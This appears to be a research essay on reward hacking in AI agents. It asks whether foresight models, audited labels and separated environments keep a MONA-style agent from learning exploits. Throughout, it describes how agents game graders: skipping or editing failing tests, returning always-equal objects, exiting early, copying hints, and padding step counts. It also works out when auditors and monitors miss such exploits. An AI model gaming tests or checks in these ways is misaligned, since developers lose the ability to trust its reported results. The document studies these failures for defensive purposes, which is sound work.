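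An example can separate the three. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails four of its ten tests. It can mark those four as "skip", so that the test report lists no failures, and then submit. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the report lists no failures. Honest repair earns this reward 70% of the time, and skipping the tests and then submitting earns it 90% of the time.

Researchers could train one foresight model on episodes that include skipping and another on the same data with those episodes removed. They would use both models to score the skip, then score it again using the second model with the failure count hidden. They would then run many episodes to completion from that step and average the reward. The figures below are invented.

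| Cause of the high score | Trained with skipping | Trained without skipping | Without skipping, failure count hidden | Reward actually earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inheritance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Extension from the failure count | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Prediction error | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 or 0.9 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the grader counts skipped tests as failures, so skipping rarely raises the reward, and a model trained on examples of skipping predicts this. Real scores would probably reflect more than one of these causes. If removing the skipping episodes lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6, inheritance would account for about a third of the 0.9.

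Fresh episodes correct a prediction error, but they confirm an extended score, which then becomes inherited. In the earlier example, a score could be inherited only if the continuation policy completed the exploit more than 40% of the time, but a score can be extended even if the policy has never completed it. A MONA agent would get 0.9 for skipping and 0.7 for honest repair, and the grader would reward the submission immediately, so the agent could learn the whole hack without any refit.

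### Features that go with success

Reward models seem to rely on features that merely accompany good answers. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, found that the usual training can't separate signals that depend on the context from artifacts that don't. The paper's fix, adding constructed examples to the training data, improved both the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained with it.

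That remedy would work for a confident tone, which doesn't make a program pass its tests, but not for the failure count, on which the grader bases its reward. A model that ignored the count would predict the label reward less accurately, and the training data wouldn't teach it to consider how the count reached zero.

An agent can also exploit plain prediction errors, as Choudhury's agent did in ALFWorld. The Alignment Forum post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that this can happen even when the label reward is perfect.

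Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced a more extreme case in *ScalePRM*. They had a language model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on each step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on the results. The labels did not use an answer key or realized outcomes. They then used the reward model to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems.

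Without restrictions on format, the smaller model learned to append unrelated problems that it had already solved. The reward model scored the appended problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The reward model's training solutions came from ordinary sampling, before any policy had trained against it, so they probably contained few or no such additions.

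If success means a correct final answer, this is a prediction error, and checking the answer would reveal it immediately. It would be extension if the label reward came from a grader that the appended problem also fooled. The experiment is unusual in showing a scoring model, not a policy, fail on a new exploit. But the model judged finished solutions rather than forecasting how unfinished ones would turn out, so the experiment is indirect evidence about foresight.

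Rahman and colleagues also saw agents exploit the formulas that turned step judgements into rewards. One formula was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the model accepts the whole solution. A rejected solution with one bad step in five earns 0.32. If the agent splits its good steps until only one in twenty is bad, it earns 0.38, and the agents did learn to inflate their step counts. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and agents responded by putting the entire solution into one step.

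The last two exploits are little evidence of what the reward model had learned, because the flaw was in the arithmetic applied to its scores. A MONA agent would gain nothing from diluting a bad step among good ones, since it trains on each step's reward separately. MONA would still have a problem if the agent put everything into one step, because its protection depends on small steps.

After Rahman and colleagues required a single marked answer with nothing after it, the policy trained with their best reward model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the correct answers. An unfamiliar exploit can therefore ruin an otherwise very good scoring model, but a simple rule can sometimes fix the problem once someone notices it.

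### Predicting what the evaluator accepts

An agent that has learned what its evaluator checks is more worrying than one that knows only a list of tricks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such knowledge during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the model could exploit in three ways. It could return an object that compared equal to anything, exit before a test failed, or add a file that changed how the tests ran.

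At each checkpoint, they showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the evaluator would accept it, and by what mechanism. The model didn't see any test results. Two other language models graded its replies from 0 to 5.

| What the model had begun to do | Training step |
| --- | --- |
| Assess whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predict what the evaluator accepts | 47 |
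| Explain how to exploit the gap | 103 |
| Hack in at least 25% of attempts, on two evaluations running | 164 |

These replies also predicted later hacking. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions, and 20 steps later their hack rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25%.

At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and changed the reward. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the third, which soon made up 85% to 91% of its hacks. Under a correct reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the replies hardly changed. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

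The policy picked up this knowledge as a by-product, whereas a foresight model is trained solely to predict what the label reward accepts. A capable foresight model would probably learn at least as much about the evaluator as the policy did, provided its data revealed the same gaps. The persistence under a correct reward also matters for developers who build a foresight model from a copy of their agent. If the agent once trained on a flawed reward, the copy may retain what the agent learned from it, even if every episode used to fit the foresight model is clean.

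The study doesn't show that a model can assign value to an exploit it has never seen. The flawed tests rewarded all three exploits from the start, and the paper includes an example of one at step 40, so the model had this knowledge before hacking became frequent, but some hacking had already occurred. When the model moved to the remaining exploit, it may likewise have been returning to something it had already tried. A proper test would block one exploit from the beginning, train a predictor on the other two, and then have it score the third.

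### Hacks learned from filtered data

Even data that looks clean can teach a policy to hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The system prompt instructed the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing the wrong ones, and it special-cased them 28% of the time. The researchers removed every such solution, using a language-model judge and then manual checks, and kept 146 without hacks. They then fine-tuned the model on these without that system prompt.

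After fine-tuning, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind, nearly as much as a model given ordinary training on hacks alone. Hacking fell when the experimenters left the original prompt in place during training. The increase probably came from the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%.

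The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The dataset was small, and Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today. They also didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

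A value predictor wouldn't copy this reasoning, because it is trained to predict a label, not the next word. It could still learn to score the reasoning too highly, because deleting hacks from the data also deletes the evidence against the steps that lead to them. Suppose test-focused reasoning ends in honest success 50% of the time, a hack 40% of the time and failure 10% of the time, while neutral reasoning succeeds 80% of the time. If the hacks stay in the data with a label of 0, test-focused reasoning scores 0.5. If a filter removes them, its score rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which is above the 0.8 for neutral reasoning. A MONA agent would then get more approval for the reasoning that tends to produce hacks.

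Filtering is even riskier when it relies on the flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can pass by solving the problem or by editing either file. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 sample solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of these were hacks.

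Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. Several others learned to hack after first imitating the filtered solutions, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended with hack rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack. In experiments with smaller models, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks between 5% and 20%. Models trained with the smallest share were the slowest to start hacking.

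The imitation also influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the filtered solutions, almost always disabled the test. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the target number instead. The choice of hack seems to reflect the solutions a model imitated more than a general tendency to exploit loopholes, although Khalifa and colleagues also found that the trained models exploited visible tests in coding problems outside the game.

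A 1.2% rate of hacking in the training data could matter more for a value predictor than for a policy. A policy that imitated the data perfectly would hack about 1.2% of the time until reinforcement made hacking more common. A value predictor instead scores a step by averaging the outcomes of episodes that contain a similar step. If every attempt to disable the test was rewarded, an accurate predictor would score that step near 1, however rare it was in the dataset. The predictor needs only enough examples to recognise the step, and 190 may well be enough.

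Behavioural tests can miss smaller changes entirely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. The model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, it was trained on was bad. But an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active at 5%, when the behavioural score was still zero. This is weak evidence about value predictors, which don't adopt a character when they score a step, but a better reason to doubt that a few clean test results show what a model has learned from slightly contaminated data.

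### The same wrong answer on many tasks

Whether an exploit spreads to new tasks may depend on how many tasks reward it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probability of giving each one. The checker always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to 64.

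Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. The table gives the change in this share, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, standard step size | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, step size three times larger | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
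| GRPO | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

The 2.8-point rise is smaller than its margin of error, but the difference between the columns appeared at every step size where training was stable. Sharing parameters between problems caused this difference. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer had an effect.

Every problem that accepts the wrong answer pushes its probability up on the others, and every problem that rejects it pushes it down. Under simplifying assumptions, the answer gains on the correct one, to a first approximation, when

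$$u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in U} w_x}{\sum_x w_x} > \bar V$$

Here $U$ is the set of problems that accept the wrong answer, and $\bar V$ is the model's current pass rate. The weight $w_x$ grows with how often the model gives that answer on problem $x$ and how strongly an update on $x$ affects other problems. Li and colleagues stress that this describes only one of several influences of similar size.

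A value predictor has a close counterpart. Suppose it can recognise an exploit but not the tasks on which the exploit works, and $n_x$ training episodes used the exploit on task $x$. Minimizing squared error then gives the exploit the score

$$f = \frac{\sum_{x \in U} n_x}{\sum_x n_x}$$

which is the share of attempts that earned a reward. If disabling the tests worked in 90% of attempts, the predictor would score it at 0.9 on a new task where nobody had tried it. That would beat an honest step with an average value of 0.7. A trick that worked in 5% of attempts would lose.

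This result carries over better than most findings about policies, because any shared predictor generalizes by averaging across tasks. The exploit is new to the task but already in the data, which makes it hard to classify as either inheritance or extension. The experiment used a tiny model, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its initial training, so it can't show how often real agents would discover such an exploit.

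### Errors that the base model already made

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) offers contrary evidence from real test suites. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 Python problems, rewarding one group for passing the original tests (about three per problem) and the other for passing a larger set (about 105 per problem). In the first group, a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set counted as a rewarded false positive.

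Such programs made up about 15% of the main model's rewarded programs, and this share didn't grow over 400 training steps. It also didn't grow in two other model families, even in 800-step runs, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of the longer runs. On new problems, the models trained on the weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main model and found that about 48% were genuinely wrong programs, while most of the rest resulted from time limits or faults in the larger test set.

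Zhang then sampled the models as they were before training. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent false positives, the same wrong output appeared among the untrained models' accepted errors at least as often as among the trained models'. The weak tests seem to have selected errors that the models already made, rather than taught them new ones. A count based on 16 samples per problem from the untrained model also predicted well where false positives would later occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

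These results may be consistent with the others. Li and colleagues suggest that most false positives in Zhang's study are each specific to one problem, while editing a test file works on every problem, though nobody has measured the overlap in either setting. But Li's model suppressed problem-specific errors, while Zhang's models kept making them at a constant rate.

Incentives offer another explanation. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training gives little incentive to write wrong programs unless they are easier to produce. Exploits such as disabling the tests are often easier than honest work. A foresight model trained on Zhang's rewards would tend to score the early steps of right and wrong programs about equally, so it would not push a MONA agent toward the wrong ones. The exceptions would be problems that the agent can hardly ever solve honestly, where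 a wrong program that passes may be its only way to get reward.

False positives can also become more common among all programs while their share of passing programs stays constant. If that share stayed at 15% while the pass rate rose from 50% to 60%, false positives would rise from 7.5% to 9% of all programs.

For ordinary errors in test suites, Zhang's evidence deserves more weight than the multiplication experiment. It comes from real tests and three model families, and Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs in a single step, so the study can't rule out multi-step exploits a stronger agent might find. Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, which had easy exploits available, went from honest work to frequent hacking in fewer than 200 steps.

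If Zhang's result extends to foresight models, most rewarded errors will already be in the first batch of training episodes, and inheritance will matter more than extension. But an exploit can be missing from a dataset simply because it's rare. A developer who draws 16 samples has an 85% chance of missing an error that occurs 1% of the time. Zhang found 74 problems that showed no false positives in the first check but produced them once training had generated more programs.

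## Labelling with audited outcomes

Removing exploits from the training data also removes the examples a foresight model needs to learn to score them low. Developers could instead keep those episodes and label them with a better measurement. The agent would still train on a reward that is quick to compute, such as whether its code passes a test suite, because every episode needs a score. The foresight model would learn from audited outcomes, which come from a slower and more trusted check, such as an expert reading the code or an investigator looking at the results weeks later. Auditors need to check only a sample of episodes, since the model generalizes from the labels it gets.

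The model then approximates $E[A \mid s,a]$, where $A$ is the audited outcome, instead of $E[R \mid s,a]$. Perfect audits would work like the ideal labels in Camera Dropbox, so refitting would lower a setup action's score as the agent got better at the exploit. The agent could still learn the payoff step from the unaudited reward, but the approval would not train it to set up that step.

### The case for hindsight

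There is a good argument for judging an AI's actions after their results are known. A person who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the two kinds of feedback as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[U(s,z)]$$

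Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what they then believe about the world, and $U$ is how well things can be expected to go for them. Hindsight replaces their belief with that of a world model $P$, which has internal state $w$. Developers can keep $w$ independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt. The AI can still influence what the person does, but it gains nothing from making them too optimistic.

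Their method simulates the person's decision and its result, then shows both to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who couldn't see the features of three products. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the results. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, training made the simulated customers more satisfied but worse off. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

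Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0, buying a product without the required feature as −1, and buying a suitable product as the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the result (1 to 5) | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
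| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks, as it did when a frozen model made the loan decisions. Much of this disagreement depends on what the rater sees at the end. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who didn't buy got no further information. If a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would have seen no bad result. An agent working over many steps has more chances to arrange a result that looks good, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage settings will need other forms of simulation.

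### How many exploits an audit can miss

Suppose developers collect 1,000 episodes that follow a setup action. The unaudited reward scores 900 of them as successes, but 600 of those used an exploit. The measured value of the setup action is therefore 0.9, and its true value is 0.3. An alternative action that doesn't set up an exploit has a true value of 0.35.

Auditing a random 100 of the episodes gives an estimate near 0.3 with a standard error of

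$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

That is enough to tell 0.3 from 0.9 but not from 0.35. If the honest action's value also comes from 100 audits, the setup action will score higher by chance about 22% of the time. With 1,000 audits of each, this falls below 1%.

Now suppose the auditors miss one exploit in five and make no other mistakes. They count 120 of the 600 exploits as honest successes, which raises the setup action's expected label to 0.42, above the honest action's. More audits then make the wrong ranking more likely. The chance that the setup action comes out ahead is about 85% with 100 audits of each action and over 99.9% with 1,000.

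In general, if a step's true value is $v$, a share $h$ of its episodes score well through an exploit, and auditors miss a share $m$ of these, the label averages $v + mh$. An honest action worth $V$ keeps its lead only if

$$m < \frac{V-v}{h}$$

In this example the limit is 0.083, so auditors have to catch more than eleven exploits in twelve. If the setup action had no honest use, with $v$ at 0 and $h$ at 0.9, they could miss more than a third. Audits therefore need to be most reliable for setup actions that are also fairly good honest steps, which auditors are probably least inclined to suspect.

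A miss rate of one in five is also ambiguous. Each exploit might have a 20% chance of getting past the auditors, or a fifth of the exploits might be of a kind they never catch. If that kind has its own recognisable setup action, with the same mix of outcomes as before, the foresight model would learn to score that action at 0.9, as if there had been no audit.

### What a few perfect audits can do

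*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't, in general, avoid audits by analysing the data they already have more closely. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. Any rule for which accepted responses are truly correct can be reversed, so that the correct ones become errors and the errors become correct. The verifier accepts the same responses under both rules, so the prompts, responses, rewards and updates are identical. A monitor with access only to this record must give the same verdict under both rules, so it is wrong under one of them.

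A foresight model fitted to the verifier's labels has the same limitation. But the proof allows for outside knowledge. Anyone who knows what the task requires can rule out one of the two rules, and a foresight model built from a language model may encode some of that knowledge.

Moya and colleagues also tested how far audits help. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. They first trained the model to produce a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Twenty rounds of ordinary training then raised the share of answers the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

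Their remedy estimates from audits how the network would have to change to produce more accepted errors, then pushes it the other way. If $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $P_\perp$ removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Any probability taken from errors must then go to correct responses.

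| Share of accepted responses audited | Audits per run | Final correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 72 | 95.2% |
| All | 293 | 97.2% |

A simpler version without $P_\perp$ learned more slowly but ended about as well, so most of the credit belongs to the audits.

The method also works when some responses are more likely to be audited than others. If a response had a 5% chance of being audited, its audit result counts twenty times, which keeps the estimate correct on average. Developers labelling data for a foresight model could do the same, auditing half of the suspicious episodes and one in twenty of the rest. They would still need to audit some of the rest, because an exploit with no chance of being audited keeps its full value in the labels.

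These audits corrected the policy directly, on a task with a single response, so the experiment is indirect evidence about foresight models. The audit labels were also exact, and Moya and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover systematic mistakes by the auditors, which reversed the ranking in the 1,000-episode example.

### Which mistakes do harm

Measuring the harm from a checker's mistakes requires a task where the correct judgement of every answer is known. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task built from access-control rules. A rule set allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The language model must explain a decision, and its true reward depends on whether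 it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

The researchers then made seven kinds of degraded verifier. Before any training, they measured each one's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, from a starting true reward of 0.731. Some of the results were:

| What the verifier checks | Selection error | True reward after training |
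| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, exactly | 0 | 0.871 |
| Everything, but it confuses three related features | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Whether the explanation cites the features that mattered, ignoring extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifiers in the third and fourth rows score explanations too highly because they miss irrelevant features, which the model learned to add. One late explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision. By the end, the reward from the fourth verifier was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen.

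The verifier that checked only the decision had by far the worst selection error but did less damage. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A verifier's mistakes do the most harm when the agent can keep increasing its reward by exploiting them.

Per unit of selection error, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. In ten replication runs, the verifier in the fourth row always lowered true reward, but the size of the drop varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain why. The finding that optimistic verifiers do more damage therefore deserves more confidence than the exact ratio.

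In the 1,000 episodes, an auditor with higher overall accuracy can still rank the two actions wrongly. If an auditor gets a random 20% of all labels wrong, the setup action's label becomes 0.38 and the honest action's 0.41. The honest action still ranks higher, though showing this takes about three times as many audits. The auditor who misses one exploit in five gets only 12% of the setup episodes wrong and none of the honest ones, but ranks the setup action higher.

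Miss rates can also rise as the agent changes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, while a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the agent's newly earned credits a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

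| Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training, medical | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier's 82.9% was measured on answers from a model that had not yet trained against it. By the end of training, most of the answers newly credited to the agent were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

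An agent with audited approval trains against a prediction of the audit, not the audit itself, so this should happen more slowly. But each refit teaches the foresight model which setup actions lead to exploits that auditors miss. If the miss rate in the example rose from one in five to two in five, the setup action's label would rise from 0.42 to 0.54. Developers would have to remeasure the miss rate on each new agent's episodes.

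A second audit may help less than expected, because auditors can make the same mistakes. If two auditors each miss 20% of exploits independently, and a success counts only if both accept it, they miss 4% together. The setup action's label then falls to 0.324, below the honest action's. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that their verifiers failed in the same ways. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits, with nearly the same proportion of each kind of error. For example, both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. If two auditors miss the same exploits, the label stays at 0.42. Consensus filtering of Monte Carlo labels has the same weakness.

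A stronger auditor can't make up for an incomplete checklist either, because an audit that follows a fixed list will pass exploits the list doesn't cover. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred its answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

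### Episodes that nobody can audit

Moya and colleagues assume that an audit can reveal the truth about any accepted response. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) assumes the opposite. It considers an AI that first imitates people and then improves through reinforcement learning. People understand its behaviour at first, so they can rule out measurement tampering. Later its behaviour may become too hard to follow, and then nobody can tell which successes are real.

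Their four datasets reproduce this situation. In each, a trusted set contains only cases simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are right, so by design it contains no tampering. An untrusted set mixes real successes with faked ones, with labels that don't distinguish them. Researchers may not audit a sample of the untrusted set, because it represents episodes that people don't understand.

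In one dataset, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault, and three measurements indicate whether it is still there. A program might remove the diamond and leave a rock of the same hardness, or rewrite the function that prints the vault's contents. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to adapt the models to detect faked successes.

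A clumsy attempt at tampering often falsifies one measurement but not the others, so in one method the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise such disagreements. It did best on a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, though still far worse than a classifier trained on true labels. On the dataset closest to ordinary practice, which consists of programs and their tests, no method performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on true labels.

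Some classifiers trained on the trusted stories alone did worse than chance, ranking faked successes above real ones. Developers who can audit only simple episodes could face the same problem. Their labels would be accurate, but the foresight model would have to generalise from them to more complicated episodes, where it might score the exploit too highly.

The benchmarks are limited evidence about trained agents, because the researchers wrote or prompted the tampering themselves instead of letting an agent discover it. They also describe the diamond dataset as the least realistic of the four. Still, the distinction they drew determines whether audited labels are an option. An expert with enough time can usually tell whether a short program works, but it is much less clear who could audit a year of business decisions by an AI that understands the business better than the auditors do.

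### Perfect labels in Camera Dropbox

Heath tried something close to the best case, in which the audit makes no mistakes. In Camera Dropbox, where blocking a camera lets the agent score twice, the simulator records whether each episode ended in the intended behaviour or in the hack. Heath sampled moments from recorded episodes and trained two logistic classifiers on the time step, the state and the action. The approval was

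$$r^A(s,a) = P(\text{intended} \mid s,a) - P(\text{hack} \mid s,a)$$

This formula treats a detected hack as worse than a failure, with a label of −1 instead of 0. That would make audited labels much more tolerant of mistakes. In the example where auditors miss one exploit in five, the setup action's label would fall from 0.42 to

$$0.3 + 0.12 - 0.48 = -0.06$$

and the auditors would have to miss more than 54% of exploits before it overtook the honest action's 0.35. The price is that false alarms cost twice as much. The penalty also does nothing about exploits of a kind that auditors never recognise.

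Heath varied the number of training examples for the classifiers (512 or 2,048), the method of calibrating their probabilities, the agent's planning horizon and the length of training. None of the runs with learned approval returned to the heavy hacking seen in ordinary training. The best run used 512 examples and a one-step horizon, and it had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

Its training was too short to show whether learned approval is safe. Episodes last up to 50 steps, so its 1,536 training steps amount to about 30 full-length episodes, and the longest runs, at 3,072 steps, amount to about 60. The best run's average true return was −0.363. An agent that succeeded in 11.9% of episodes and timed out in the rest would average about −0.33, so the best run's agent probably spent most of its time achieving nothing.

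The 91.5% hacking rate for ordinary training comes from runs hundreds of times longer, so it isn't a fair comparison. A fair one would use equally short runs of ordinary training. If those also showed no hacking, the zero rate would not be evidence that the method prevents it. Heath also notes that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad.

Longer runs would show whether perfect labels can produce a capable agent, but they wouldn't test the main worry about audits, because the labels already identify every hack. Testing that worry would require training Heath's classifiers on labels that mark some hacks as intended behaviour, and raising the share of mislabelled hacks from run to run until the agent starts blocking the camera.

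## Separating the foresight model's data from exploitable environments

Audits correct the labels of episodes that contain exploits. Developers can also try to keep exploits, or the reward for them, out of the foresight model's data from the start. Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug in a repository, and its only training reward is 1 if the repository's tests pass when it submits. It earns this reward 70% of the time if it starts by patching the faulty code, and 95% of the time if it starts by editing the failing test to accept the wrong output.

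A foresight model trained on such episodes would score the edit at 0.95 and the patch at 0.7, so a MONA agent would learn to edit tests. The model would learn to score the edit this highly only if some training episodes contain completed exploits, the label reward is high for those exploits, and the model can distinguish the edit from other steps. Developers can interfere with these conditions in six main ways.

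| Separation | What it breaks | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments where the exploit is impossible | Exploits never succeed in the data | Unknown exploits, and guesses about unfamiliar steps |
| Policies that don't exploit | Nobody completes the exploit | The flawed reward, and honest steps that resemble the setup |
| Freezing the model before training the agent | The agent's later exploits never reach the labels | Exploits in the first batch, and the model's errors |
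| A label reward the agent never trains on | Known exploits earn no label | Exploits that satisfy both rewards |
| Removing detected exploits | Fewer exploits in the data | Exploits that the detector misses |
| A simulator without the exploitable feature | The exploit fails in simulated episodes | The simulator's own errors |

### Environments where the exploit fails

Developers can make the test files read-only, so that no training episode contains a successful edit to them. The foresight model's score for such an edit then depends on how the model generalizes. It might score the edit like any other small change to a file. But a model that relies on the number of failing tests, as in the example of skipped tests, would treat the edit as progress and might score it at 0.9.

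Alternatively, developers can allow the edit and quietly restore the original tests before grading. The data then contain edits that did not affect the grade. An edit's label is 0 if the policy submits straight afterward, and averages 0.5 if the policy goes on to fix the code half the time. Either way, the edit scores below the patch. Restoring the files is therefore better than locking them, provided the policy that collects the data sometimes tries the edit.

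Both measures cover only the exploits that developers know about. Developers make many coding tasks by rolling a public repository back to before a bug was fixed, then rewarding the agent if its version passes tests that the real fix passes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that careless preparation can leave later history in the repository, where the agent can look up the real fix. A model did this on a task from the web framework Django during early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents. Models also copied code from leftover build files and a parallel source folder. The researchers deleted these leftovers and began restoring the test files. A foresight model trained before the clean-up could have learned that searching the history leads to success, even if the tests were well protected.

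In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where agents use tools to do multi-step tasks, hardening the environments to close loopholes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making the agents' work less correct. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Developers who can harden the environments used for the foresight model's data should usually train the agent in them too. Collecting that data separately makes more sense when the protection is too slow or expensive to run in every training episode.

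### Policies that don't exploit

Human programmers rarely cheat on their own tests, but they do edit them, for example when a test is wrong or the program's intended behaviour has changed, and the tests usually pass afterwards. A foresight model trained on their work may learn that test edits predict success and give the agent's test edits the same credit, even when those edits are cheating.

Choudhury's paper on AgentPRM also describes InversePRM, which uses demonstrations differently. It treats expert steps as positive examples and the agent's own steps as negative ones, and adds new agent episodes each round. This would penalize test edits if the agent made them much more often than the experts did, but it would also penalize any good strategy that the experts never used.

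An early model is a cheaper source of data, but it may already exploit its environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of safety grid worlds, found that leading models gamed the reward before any training on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents, whose average hacking rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% of runs. When the prompt included a rule about valid solutions, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek's did not fall.

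Developers could collect data before hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting, from a few reference runs, when hacking will increase sharply in a planned training run. However, a foresight model can give an exploit a high score even if it is rare. If an early model edits tests in 20 of 10,000 episodes and earns the reward in 19 of those 20, an accurate foresight model scores the edit at 0.95.

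### Freezing the model

If developers fit the foresight model once and freeze it, the agent's later exploits can't raise the setup action's score through a refit. But the model is still trained on the first batch of episodes. Editing a test takes so little practice that the agent can do it that early, and those 20 edits would be enough to make the frozen model score the setup action highly.

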